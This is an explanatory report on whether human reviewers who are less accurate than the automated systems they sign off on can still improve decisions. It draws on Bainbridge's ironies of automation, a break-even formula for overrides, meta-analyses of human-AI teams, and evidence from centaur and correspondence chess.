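# Human reviewers who are less competent than the automated systems they oversee

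## What it means to review a system that knows better

Human oversight of automated systems means having a person watch what a machine decides and step in when it goes wrong. Hospitals use it for software that analyses scans, banks for software that scores loan applicants, and courts for software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Often the machine's output takes effect only after a person approves it, a step called the *sign-off*. In this report, the *system* is the automated decision-maker or adviser, and the *reviewer* is the person who can accept, change or block its output. A reviewer is *outclassed* when his or her unaided judgments in the field are, on average, less accurate than the system's.

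Machines now outscore specialists on some tests that specialists wrote. On GPQA, a set of doctoral-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology, experts with PhDs answer roughly 65% correctly. The strongest GPT-4 baseline scored 39% when the test came out in late 2023, and by 2026 the leading model scored about 94%. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article of July 2026, reports these figures and concedes that the comparison is not perfectly clean. Answering an exam question is also very different from making a decision about a patient. Still, if reviewers would do a system's work less well than the system does, it is fair to ask what their approval adds.

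### Bainbridge's irony

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised this question long before modern AI, in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, about process plants and aircraft cockpits. She observed that engineers install an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to monitor whether it is doing the job well.

Her first objection to this arrangement is that even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour, as vigilance experiments had shown. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

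Even an alert operator needs to know what correct behaviour looks like. In a batch process, where temperatures and pressures have to follow a set path over time, that takes special training or special displays. Even with these, he cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, because if engineers can fully specify how to make a decision, a computer will make it faster than a person, weigh more factors and apply the criteria more exactly. He can only judge, at what Bainbridge calls a "meta-level", whether the decisions look acceptable. For example, he can ask why the reactor is heating up when the recipe calls for cooling, even if he cannot recompute the valve settings.

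She doubted that even this made sense. If the plant uses a computer because human judgment is not good enough, what standard can the human use to decide which of the computer's decisions to accept? She concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task."

Her argument rests on two premises that may not hold for every review. The first is that the operator has to check decisions as the process runs, but she closes the paper by remarking that people who are not under time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. She also says that if the operator must follow the details, the computer has to decide by methods and at a pace that a person can follow, even where that is technically less efficient. The second premise is that engineers can specify the decision fully, which was a fair description of a controller in 1983. A system that has learned from examples follows no written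 rules that a reviewer could check it against. But the reviewer still has a chance to catch its errors, since whatever was missing from the examples may be missing from the system's judgment too.

The same irony applies to AI. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, note that developers build many AI systems to improve on human experts, and that those same experts then oversee them, for instance in parts of medical diagnostics. The gap can also grow with use, because skills fade without practice. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. The World Economic Forum article raises the same worry about a present-day lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI and writes none.

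### Four ways of being less competent

In the last step of her argument, Bainbridge infers that a person who could not have made a better decision cannot tell which decisions to accept. Whether this follows depends on how the person falls short, which can happen in at least four ways.

A reviewer who is worse than the system on average can still be better on some cases. Across a hundred journeys, a satellite navigation system will find quicker routes than a village resident, but the resident knows that the ford floods after heavy rain. Her knowledge helps only if she can tell when it applies. If she ignores the system whenever she has a hunch about a road, she will get home later than a neighbour who always follows its directions.

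A reviewer may also be able to check an answer they could never have produced. Someone who has given up on a hard sudoku can verify a finished grid in a minute or two by checking each row, column and box for a repeated digit. Bainbridge's step fails outright here, because checking an answer does not require the skill needed to find one. But many decisions have no such check. A bank officer reviewing a loan approval learns whether it was right only when the borrower repays or defaults, perhaps years later.

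Some reviewers are as skilled as the system they review but slower. A shopper can add up sixty prices as correctly as a supermarket till, but not with a queue behind him. He does worse than the till only when time is short, which is the situation that the argument about real-time checking fits best. More time would solve the problem, and he could partly solve it by taking one receipt in twenty home and checking it carefully.

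Reviewers who lack the concepts to follow an answer are in the worst position. A ten-year-old checking her parents' tax return may notice that a page is missing or that the total has too many zeros, but she does not know how to ask whether the accountant was right to spread the cost of a van over several years. Extra time would not help her much, and an explanation would help only if it taught her some accounting.

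Real reviewers mix these positions. A doctor may know something about the patient that the software was never given, but not know why the software rated the scan as it did. Sterz and colleagues say such a person needs *epistemic access*, which means knowing enough about the situation to see that something is at risk and which action would avert it. They do not require perfect knowledge, which leaves some room for a reviewer less competent than the system. They also doubt that a person without the necessary competence is likely to be effective, if such a person can be effective at all.

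### Review that changes results and review that does not

Review is *substantive* when it changes some outputs and makes the results better than the system alone would have made them. It is *nominal* when it formally takes place but leaves the results no better than the system's own. Because both definitions depend on results, a nominal reviewer may approve everything unread, or may work hard, change many outputs and make the results worse.

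Human review can make an automated system's decisions less accurate. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports a lie-detection experiment in which participants saw the predictions of a model that was right 90% of the time. Their accuracy was 76%, well above chance but well below what they would have scored by always agreeing with the model. Telling them about the model's accuracy and confidence did not close the gap. Participants given a much weaker model reached 57%, which was not significantly better than that model alone. People are poor at spotting lies, so these results may not apply to fields where reviewers have real expertise.

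Review can also be nominal because the reviewer has no power. Sterz and colleagues describe "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that routinely disregards the reviewer's objections. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns of an illusion of control when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reads the EU's AI Act as requiring a person who can override the system, not merely one who is present. The outclassed reviewer has a working stop button and the authority to press it, but she cannot reliably tell when she should.

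It is hard for an outsider to tell a considered approval from an absent-minded one, since both leave the same signature. One remedy in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) is to audit a sample of the reviewer's agreements for rubber-stamping, because an organisation might otherwise check only the disagreements. Another is to train reviewers on cases the trainers know to be wrong.

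A reviewer who disagrees with the system can *override* its output, replacing it with her own decision, or *flag* it for a second look without replacing it. (Gaube and colleagues also list halting the process and escalating the decision to someone else.) A mistaken override turns a right answer into a wrong one, so overriding helps only if the errors it corrects outweigh the errors it introduces. A mistaken flag mostly just takes up somebody's time, provided that whoever takes the second look is not simply swayed by the flag. Flagging is therefore considerably safer for a reviewer whose suspicions are often wrong.

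### Measuring who is better

Whether a reviewer is less competent than the system depends on how competence is measured, and the usual measures can disagree. Suppose a program reads 1,000 X-rays of injured wrists, 100 of which show a fracture. It correctly marks 90 of the fractures and wrongly marks 45 of the 900 unbroken wrists.

*Accuracy* is the share of all cases that the program gets right. It is right about 90 fractures and 855 sound wrists, or 945 of the 1,000 cases, so its accuracy is 94.5%. *Sensitivity* is the share of real fractures that it finds, here 90%. *Specificity* is the share of sound wrists that it correctly identifies as sound, here 855 out of 900, or 95%. Accuracy alone can make a program look better than it is, since one that declared every wrist sound would be right 90% of the time and would never find a fracture.

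Suppose a doctor reading the same X-rays finds only 70 of the fractures but wrongly marks just 18 sound wrists as fractured. She is right in 952 cases, slightly more than the program, but misses three times as many fractures. Judged by accuracy, the program is the less competent of the two. A hospital that cares far more about missed fractures than unnecessary splints would judge the doctor less competent, but it can't work out from the X-rays how much weight to give each kind of error.

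*Calibration* is how well a program's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a program is well calibrated, about 80% of the wrists it rates as 80% likely to be broken really are. A reviewer can then spend her time on the cases the program rates as uncertain. But an accurate program may be poorly calibrated. The same program might attach 99% certainty to every one of its 1,000 verdicts, and the reviewer couldn't use those ratings to find the 55 wrong ones. Calibration doesn't guarantee accuracy either. A program that gave each wrist in this set a 10% chance of being broken would be perfectly calibrated, but its ratings wouldn't help anyone tell which wrists were broken.

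The reviewer's task has the same structure, except that she is looking for the system's errors instead of fractures. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a detection problem in which the person looks for cues that something is wrong, such as an output that breaks a known rule of the field or a case unlike those in the system's training data. With the wrist program, she has 55 errors to find among 1,000 outputs. If the developers raise its accuracy to 99.5%, she has five. As errors become rarer, her position becomes more like that of Bainbridge's operator, who watches a display where almost nothing happens.

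### What people propose

Proposals for what to do with a reviewer who is less competent than the system vary. Some people would remove the review, arguing that a less accurate person will introduce more errors than she corrects. Others would keep it for cases in which the person knows something the system does not, as when a village resident knows about a local ford. A more modest proposal is to limit the reviewer to anomaly spotting, in which she looks for signs that an output or its input is abnormal without needing to know the right answer. Still others would give the reviewer tools, such as explanations of the output or software that picks out the cases that most need human review.

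The remaining group would keep the reviewer for reasons other than accuracy. Bainbridge already expected people to stay in automated plants partly because the public would not accept high-risk systems with no human component. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, distinguish nine roles that a person might play in an automated decision process. One is correcting the output, and others concern accountability or the dignity of the person affected. *Justice by Algorithm*, a paper on criminal sentencing, argues that strict limits should apply even to algorithms that match human judgment, because a sentence is partly an act of condemnation and the use of algorithms, even as advisers, threatens the value of that act.

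## When a weaker reviewer improves a stronger system's decisions

Whether a weaker reviewer corrects more errors than she introduces depends partly on her and partly on how many errors the system makes.

### The break-even condition

Let *a* be the system's accuracy. The *catch rate*, *c*, is the share of the system's wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects. The *false-override rate*, *f*, is the share of its right outputs that she replaces with wrong ones. After review, the right decisions are the right outputs she left alone plus the wrong ones she corrected:

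final accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

Review raises accuracy if this figure is greater than *a*, which happens only when

c/f > a/(1 − a)

The right-hand side is the number of correct outputs for every incorrect one. It is 9 for a system that is correct 90% of the time, 99 at 99%, and 999 at 99.9%. A reviewer can help the 99.9% system only if they are at least 999 times as likely to fix an incorrect output as to spoil a correct one.

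Suppose a program decides 1,000 insurance claims and gets 990 right. The reviewer corrects 6 of the 10 errors but spoils 2% of the right decisions, or about 20. That leaves roughly 976 right decisions, so accuracy falls from 99% to 97.6%. The ratio of her catch rate *c* to the rate *f* at which she spoils right decisions is 30, and it must be at least 99 to keep accuracy from falling. With the same catch rate, she would have to spoil no more than 6 of the 990.

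The same reviewer would improve the decisions of a less accurate program. If the program got 900 of 1,000 claims right, she would correct 60 of its 100 errors and wrongly overturn 18 of its right decisions, raising accuracy from 90% to 94.2%. If her skill stays the same, she stops being useful once the program's accuracy passes about 96.8%.

An insurer rarely knows *c* and *f*, because it would need the right answer to every claim, including the ones nobody questioned. But if each claim has only two possible answers, the insurer only needs to check the overrides. Each override either fixes an error or creates one, so review helps if and only if more than half of them are right. In the first example, the reviewer made about 26 overrides and was right in 6. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) applies the same two rates to language models that revise their own answers, so the reviewer doesn't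 have to be human.

### When one kind of mistake costs more

So far, every mistake has counted the same. Let *M* be the average cost of the system errors that the reviewer corrects, and *S* the average cost of the mistakes she introduces. Review then reduces total harm when

c/f > a/(1 − a) × S/M

Suppose the 1,000 cases are prescriptions, and the program's 10 errors are dangerous doses that it passed as safe. The reviewer again corrects 6 errors and makes 20 wrong overrides, each of which delays a safe medicine by a day. If a dangerous dose does 50 times as much harm as a day's delay, the program alone causes 500 units of harm. With the reviewer, the 4 remaining dangerous doses and 20 delays cause 220 units, so she cuts the harm by more than half even though she lowers the accuracy. The ratio she needs falls from 99 to about 2.

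In radiology and bail decisions, a few rare errors can be extremely harmful. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) argue in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* that a person who prevents some of these errors may be worth including even if the system is cheaper and more accurate on average.

This argument for a weaker reviewer works only if she catches the serious errors. If she notices misspelt names but not dangerous doses, *M* is small and weighting errors by the harm they cause weakens the case for her. It also weakens the case where intervening is more dangerous than leaving the decision alone, for example if her overrides send healthy people for surgery. Flagging a decision usually has a much smaller *S* than overriding it.

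### Why the reviewer's errors must differ from the system's

A reviewer can only correct errors that she would not have made herself. Suppose the system gets 100 cases in 1,000 wrong and the reviewer, working alone, would get 200 wrong. If the system's 100 errors are all among her 200, she catches none of them and her overrides can only do damage. If the two sets of errors do not overlap, she knows the right answer to every case the system gets wrong, and someone who could always tell which of them to believe would get all 1,000 right.

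The reviewer usually can't tell which disagreements she is right about. If her errors and the system's never overlap, they disagree on 300 of 1,000 cases, and she is right in only 100 of those disagreements. If she overrides the system every time they disagree, the final decisions are all her own, and accuracy drops from 90% to 80%. A less accurate reviewer therefore has to defer to the system in most disagreements and override it only when she has a good reason to think the case is an exception.

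One reason a weaker reviewer can improve a stronger system's decisions is *private information*, meaning facts about a case that the reviewer has and the system lacks. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied workers who use a computed risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to follow up. For some reports, the software had miscalculated the score. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers followed up almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, against about 30% of the others. The workers had other information about the case, which the miscalculation did not affect. This situation favoured the reviewers, because a software fault is unlikely to mislead a person in the same way, whereas a case that is hard in itself may well mislead both the person and the system.

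Face recognition is an example of the harder situation. A program matches two photographs if their similarity score passes a threshold, and a stricter threshold produces fewer false matches. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) collected false matches from four commercial programs at three levels of strictness. At the strictest level, a program wrongly matches between one in 100,000 and one in a million pairs of different people. The study had 801 volunteers with no training for the task, who each judged twelve pairs from one program, including three that showed the same person. The volunteers caught some of the false matches, but fewer at the stricter levels, and the number they caught also varied by program.

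A stricter threshold therefore makes it harder for the reviewer to improve on the program's decisions. False matches become rarer, so she must wrongly override fewer correct matches for her review to help, and the remaining false matches are pairs that look alike to her too. The experiment probably understates how well people can handle typical errors, since the researchers chose the most similar pairs in each range. On the other hand, the volunteers never saw the program's verdict, so it could not sway them. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites a study in which London police officers did see a live system's verdicts and judged its matches correct at three times the actual rate.

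### How much a second judgment can add

*Complementarity* means that a person and a system together do better than either does alone. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) used a slightly different test in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, asking when one person paired with one image classifier would beat both a pair of people and a pair of classifiers. In their experiment, 145 people sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven, and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five neural networks sorted the same photographs. A statistical model then combined the two answers in each pair, based on how reliable each member had been on photographs with known labels.

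In the model, each judge scores every possible label, and on average the right label scores higher. Let *h* be the size of this advantage for the human and *m* for the machine, both measured against the random noise in the scores. Let ρ be the correlation between the two judges' noise. The pair's accuracy then rises with a quantity *r*, where

r² = (h² + m² − 2ρhm) / (1 − ρ²)

A person and a network outperform two people or two networks when their *r* is larger than that of either matched pair. For two equally good judges the formula reduces to 2m²/(1 + ρ), so a second judge adds less as ρ, the correlation between the judges' noise, rises. Steyvers and colleagues estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and between 0.65 and 0.75 between two networks. A person could therefore be a better partner for a network than a second, more accurate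 network, but only within a fairly narrow range of differences in accuracy. That range would be limited even if the correlation between person and network were zero.

That comparison would suit a hospital choosing between hiring a reviewer and buying a second program. A hospital that wants to know whether the reviewer improves on the program it already has can use the same formula. The program alone has an r² of m², and adding the person raises this by

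(h − ρm)² / (1 − ρ²)

An ideal combination of the two judgments cannot lose accuracy by including the person's. It gains nothing only when *h* equals ρm, where *h* and *m* are the person's and the program's advantages on the right label and ρ is the correlation between their noise. With a correlation of 0.4, a person adds nothing if her advantage is exactly 40% of the program's. A reviewer above that level adds some accuracy. For a reviewer below it, the ideal combiner would use her answer to estimate the noise she shares with the program and subtract it, which no ordinary sign-off procedure does.

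In that experiment, though, a statistical model did the combining, which a reviewer has to do in her head. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) separates the value of what a system's output adds to a person's own knowledge from the penalty for using that output badly. A perfect reasoner incurs no penalty and always does at least as well as the system alone. The paper studies the penalty that comes from *correlation neglect*, which means treating two opinions as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence.

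Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and a program each detect 70% of cases, and each wrongly flags 1% of healthy people. A single flag means only a 6.5% chance that the patient is ill. Two flags based on separate evidence mean an 83.1% chance. If both flags come from the same shadow on the same X-ray, the second adds no information and the chance is still 6.5%, but a doctor who treats the agreement as independent confirmation will believe it is 83.1%. Amin and colleagues cite an experiment on radiologists as evidence that experts make this kind of mistake.

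They then work out when such a person should leave the decision to the system. In their model, overlap is the share of the system's evidence that the person already has, and precision is the inverse of the variance of a judge's errors. Suppose the person's own evidence is as informative as the background knowledge that everyone starts with. By their formula, the system alone outperforms the person using it once it is about 5.7 times as precise as she is at 10% overlap, 2.6 times at 25% and 1.4 times at 50%. Above 75% overlap, the two together never outperform the better of them. The less of the system's evidence a reviewer already has, therefore, the less precise she can be and still improve its decisions.

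The model is purely theoretical and includes only one of the ways people misjudge advice. Amin and colleagues argue that overlap tends to stay constant as a system improves, because the system draws more evidence from the same pool. If so, a system that keeps improving will eventually do better without any person who keeps double-counting. But people can change the overlap by working differently. For example, a doctor who examines the patient instead of rereading the scan collects evidence that the program doesn't have.

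Even someone free of this bias may not know how good the system is. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask when such a person can be sure of gaining from the system's predictions. If her errors and the system's are negatively correlated, so that one tends to guess too high when the other guesses too low, she can follow a rule guaranteed to improve on her own judgment. If the errors are positively correlated, she gets that guarantee only when the system is good enough and her own judgment poor enough, and then she mostly defers to the system. Byun and Wilder found positively correlated errors when they compared people with language models on forecasting and social science questions. Telling the models to focus on what others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it.

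### What the experiments found

The main summary of the experimental evidence is the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the system alone and the two together. The meta-analysis reports differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, the combination did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23).

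People and the system together outperformed either alone when people were the stronger party (*g* = 0.46), but performed well below the system alone when the system was stronger (*g* = −0.54). Even then, people did much better with the system's help than without it.

Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate the split. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake and identified birds in photographs, helped by a system that was 73% accurate on both tasks. On the birds, people alone scored 81% and people with the system scored 90%. On the hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and people with the system scored 69%, so they would have done better by always agreeing with it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at telling when to trust themselves. Green had concluded from earlier experiments that people's decisions about when to depart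 from an algorithm are typically wrong. At 73% accuracy, the break-even ratio is only 2.7, so the standard that the hotel-review participants missed was not high.

The pooled figures average results that vary a lot, and almost none of that variation is due to chance in sampling participants. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the average loss disappears if one counts only the studies from 2022 and 2023. A later analysis does not support reading this as a sign that newer systems or better designs were solving the problem. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier set. People with AI again beat people alone (*g* = 0.53) and again did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI's performance alone, which the second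 comparison requires. AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that the 2024 conclusion is too pessimistic because the participants had so little chance to learn. They reviewed the 74 papers behind it and found that participants in a typical study worked through about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with such feedback. When people received both feedback and explanations of the system's output, they and the system together tended to outperform the better of the two working alone (*g* = 0.30, though the uncertainty range includes zero). With explanations but no feedback, they did clearly worse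 than the better of the two (*g* = −0.31). No study varied the feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain these results.

Feedback would also be slow to help someone reviewing a very accurate system. If the system is right 99% of the time, there is about a three-in-four chance that 30 cases will contain no errors.

Another objection is that these experiments mostly tested advice. In more than 95% of the combinations in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the system's input. Under sign-off, the system has already decided, and its output stands unless the reviewer intervenes. She will probably change fewer outputs than someone who has to decide every case afresh. That would lower both her false-override rate and her catch rate, and the experiments do not show which would fall further. Many of them also measured only overall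 accuracy, which would miss the benefit of a reviewer like the one checking prescriptions, who lowers accuracy but prevents serious harm.

Steyvers and Kumar (2024), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, note that when the adviser is more accurate than the person, the person can do better by always following the advice. They ask why, legal and ethical reasons aside, anyone would then involve a person. The pooled results are not enough to settle this for any particular job, because they do not separate the errors people corrected from the correct decisions they wrongly overrode. A loss of half a standard deviation could come from people who corrected no errors, or from people who corrected many but introduced even more. Only the second group would become useful by learning to override less often.

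## Chess and Go: people working beside engines that outplay them

Participants in the experiments above typically worked through a few dozen cases in one session. Chess players have worked beside stronger engines for about two decades, with the result of each game to learn from, and in some formats they had days to consider a single move. If time and experience allow a weaker person to improve a stronger system's decisions, the records of these games should show it.

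### Advanced Chess and freestyle

Garry Kasparov was world champion when he lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997. As Kasparov (2010) recalls in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, he then asked what would happen if people and machines played as partners instead of opponents. This led to Advanced Chess, in which each player consults an engine during the game. Kasparov first played it in León, Spain, in 1998, against Veselin Topalov. He had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid chess without computers a month earlier, but their match with engines ended 3–3. The engines had cancelled out Kasparov's advantage in calculating tactics, the short forcing sequences in which one slip can lose the game.

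Freestyle tournaments later let entrants use computers without restriction. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored the largest series, the eight PAL/CSS tournaments, between 2005 and 2008. Players called a team of person and engine a *centaur*. The engines of the time were already stronger than any human, but *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) reports that a centaur consistently took first place.

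The best-known result came in 2005, when two American amateurs running three computers won a tournament that also included grandmasters with engines. Kasparov credited their skill at directing the computers to look deeply into the right positions. He concluded that weak players with engines and a good process were better than a strong engine alone and, more surprisingly, better than strong players with engines and a worse process.

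One tournament is weak evidence for such a general claim. The winners may have been lucky, and they had three computers, so their process was not the only thing that set them apart.

### Regan's test

In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013), the computer scientist Kenneth Regan compared freestyle teams with lone engines on a much larger scale. He used 850 performances from the eight PAL/CSS events and 849 by engines playing alone in the same years. A performance is a set of at least 100 moves by one entrant. About half of the engine performances came from computer championships and similar competitions, and the rest from long matches run by CEGT, a group that tests engines against each other.

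Regan then had Stockfish 4, an engine released five years after the last freestyle event, analyse the moves. He measured quality in three ways:

- *Move matching* is the share of moves that agree with Stockfish's own first choice.
- *Average error* is how much worse the moves were, by Stockfish's evaluation, than the best move available.
- *Scaled error* is the same figure with less weight on errors in lopsided positions, because players are less exact when they are clearly winning or losing.

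Half of the performances were freestyle, so teams would have filled about 50 of the top 100 places if they and lone engines had played equally well. Teams filled 85 of those places when ranked by move matching, including 8 of the top 10, but slightly fewer than half when ranked by either error measure. The engines in the CEGT matches made much smaller errors than engines in other computer events.

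The measures can disagree because move matching ignores the size of a mistake. A team that finds the best move more often, but makes worse mistakes when it misses, will do well on matching and badly on average error. Average error is probably the better guide to who would win, so Regan's results only partly support Kasparov's claim.

The comparison may also be unfair to the teams. The CEGT engines had two hours for their first 40 moves, while freestyle entrants had between 60 and 90 minutes for the whole game, plus a few seconds per move. Freestyle rules also allowed people to enter an engine on its own, so some of the 850 performances may have involved little human judgment. Stockfish usually spent less than 20 seconds analyzing each move. Regan argues that even a quick analysis picks up the overall quality of play, but his method would count a person's good move as an error if Stockfish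 didn't search deeply enough to detect its value.

### What the person contributed

In a 2024 post on Marginal Revolution, *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers*, the economist Tyler Cowen writes that the human partner decided which engine to follow when several disagreed, and usually added no chess judgment of their own. Such disagreements help a weaker player because they show which positions need more time, even if she doesn't know the right move. Software can also choose between engines. Cowen describes a 2023 system that combines up to ten differently trained versions of the chess program AlphaZero and switches to another when one gets stuck. It played better than AlphaZero alone.

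People also prepared for games by choosing engines that would surprise an opponent, adjusting the settings to exploit weaknesses in the opponent's engine, and building databases of opening moves. This preparation matters most in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and the international federation, the ICCF, allows engines.

Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world correspondence championship, describes some of his preparation in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023). In a 2017 game against Evgeny Lobanov, the reigning Russian correspondence champion, he played a bishop move that both people and engines had overlooked. In a shallow search, the move appears to lose a piece, and it becomes clear that White is winning only several moves later. Edwards had found the idea before the game and then checked it with an engine. A month later, the former world champion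 Viswanathan Anand reached the same position and played a different move.

This way of working makes overrides much safer. Edwards could play his idea out on the board and let the engine analyse the resulting positions, so he did not have to trust his own judgment over the engine's. If the idea was bad, he would usually find out before it did any harm. Most reviewers cannot test an override this way; a doctor, for example, can't try out a diagnosis on a patient and then take it back.

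### A correction that worked

Edwards also describes a game in which the engines recommended the wrong plan. After Black's 20th move in his game against Carlos Cruzado Duenas, a respected opening book gave castling as White's only continuation. Engines of the time also favoured castling, because it led to an endgame with White a pawn ahead.

But the extra pawn was worthless. Each side would have a queen and one bishop, with White's bishop confined to light squares and Black's to dark ones. Black could draw by setting up a blockade on the dark squares, where White's bishop could never challenge it. The engines counted the pawn as an advantage but did not search far enough ahead to find that White could make no progress.

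Edwards moved his rook to b5 instead (21.Rb5). This led to a different endgame, with rooks and opposite-coloured bishops. He had worked out that it was winning, and he won on move 77. He says the evaluation was well beyond the depth the engines could search, but within reach of a hard-working human.

Edwards could correct the engines by recognising a type of position in which their evaluations were unreliable and studying it closely, without having to calculate better than they did move by move. His errors therefore differed from theirs in a way he could identify in advance, as an outclassed reviewer's must. But Edwards is a world champion describing his successes, and he doesn't say how many of his ideas turned out to be wrong. His examples show that such corrections were possible, but not how often someone who tried them would benefit.

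### Why these corrections became rare

Edwards believes that engines based on neural networks have nearly closed this gap. When he had them analyse his old games, they found serious errors in almost all of them. He thinks the main remaining hope is to exploit small advantages by manoeuvring for a long time while the pawns stay fixed, because the benefit may lie too far ahead for an engine to find.

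He tried this in the world championship final, against Sergey Osipov. He planned to provoke Black into advancing one pawn step by step until White could break through on the other side of the board. It took 37 moves to get the pawn as far as b5. He believed he could force it further, but this would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules then allow a draw. He tried something else, and the game was drawn.

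Even his title depended little on corrections of this kind. He won two games and drew the other fourteen. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) reports that one win came from an opponent's apparent clerical error in entering a move, and the other from a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. Among the 120 games that didn't involve that player, the magazine counted only one ordinary decisive game.

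Figures from the Correspondence Chess League of America (CCLA) show how draws have come to dominate the world championship finals.

| Final | Years | Games drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 26% |
| 10th | 1978–1984 | 43% |
| 16th | 1999–2004 | 54% |
| 22nd | 2007–2010 | 59% |
| 26th | 2010–2015 | 82% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 93% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 88% |

The 34th final began in December 2024. By August 2026, players had finished 54% of its games, all of them draws, according to Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2026). The remaining games may still produce some wins, since drawn games could well finish sooner than games in which one side is pressing for a win.

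The decline seems to have begun earlier than Edwards implies. He says the new engines arrived in the two years before his 2023 article, but more than nine in ten games in the 2017–2019 final were already draws. Conventional engines had probably removed most of the opportunities before neural networks took over.

A draw does not prove that the people contributed nothing, since two players who both improve on their engines will also tend to draw. But to win, a player has to reach a position that the opponent and the opponent's engine cannot hold. As engines improve, fewer such positions remain to be found, so the break-even condition has become much harder to meet. Organisers have started to look for other ways to separate the players. Readers commenting on ChessBase's *Not all draws are the same* (2025) discuss a scoring system that gives three points out of four to the side with more material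 left at the end of a drawn game.

### Does skill at chess help?

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) tested whether the best chess players add the most when people work with engines. They followed 112 players through 3,281 tournaments of three kinds. In conventional chess, people played without help. In centaur chess, they could consult an engine at any time. In engine chess, the engine played the whole game, and people only chose, adjusted and supervised it.

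Chess players have an Elo rating, calculated from their past results. The players in the study had an average rating of just over 1,800, and their engines averaged 3,155. Ratings for people and engines are only roughly comparable, but taken literally, a gap this size means the person would score about one point in 2,400 games against the engine.

In conventional games, a player rated 183 points higher (one standard deviation in this group) was about 22 percentage points more likely to win. In centaur games, a higher rating brought only a very small reduction in the risk of losing. The strength of a player's engine did not predict results either, presumably because everybody could get a good one. Draws rose from 39% of conventional games to 54% of centaur games and 77% of engine games.

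Some people were consistently better than others at working with engines. Krakowski and colleagues rated each player's skill in centaur chess from earlier centaur results. A player one standard deviation above average on this measure was 7.6 percentage points more likely to win a centaur game. This skill was unrelated to ordinary chess rating. In engine chess the two may have been negatively related, but the evidence is only 84 observations.

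Predicting players' later results from their past results reveals little about what their skill consists of. As a check, Krakowski and colleagues counted how many different engines each player had used, and found that players who had used more engines lost fewer centaur games. They found no published explanation of how people add value in engine tournaments, possibly because players keep their settings secret.

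An organisation that chooses reviewers by how well they do the job unaided may therefore be using the wrong criterion. But the study compares centaurs only with other centaurs, not with engines playing alone, so a player could rank highly either by finding moves the engine had missed or by overriding fewer of the engine's good moves than other people did. Everyone in the study also belonged to the international chess federation and knew the game well, so the results don't show that chess knowledge is useless.

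### Finding the few moves where the weaker player is right

Testing whether a weaker player can still contribute takes thousands of games, which is difficult with real people, so Shoresh and Loewenstein used two neural networks. Maia learned from human games and imitates a strong club player rated about 1,900. Leela learned only by playing against itself. The two played as a team against Stockfish. The team played any move they agreed on. When they disagreed, a "manager" chose between their suggestions, which is the same problem a reviewer faces when deciding whether to override a system.

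In the first test, Maia and Leela were about equally strong. Counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, Maia alone averaged 0.40 per game against Stockfish and Leela alone 0.35. With a stronger version of Stockfish as manager, the team scored about 0.48. When this manager searched much deeper, the team still scored only 0.50, although the manager would have scored 0.94 at that depth by choosing its own moves. The team did better, at 0.54, when the manager was a network trained on the results of the team's games. This network saw only the board, not the moves Maia and Leela had suggested.

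Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that the expert manager's own strength held it back, because it judged each move as if an expert would play the rest of the game, when Maia and Leela would. The trained network had learned from experience which partner did better in which positions. It had also learned something about chess without being taught the rules, since it paid more attention to pieces under attack than to others.

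To estimate how much the team could gain in principle, they also built a manager that played out both suggestions against the actual opponent and picked the one with the better result. This manager scored 0.80.

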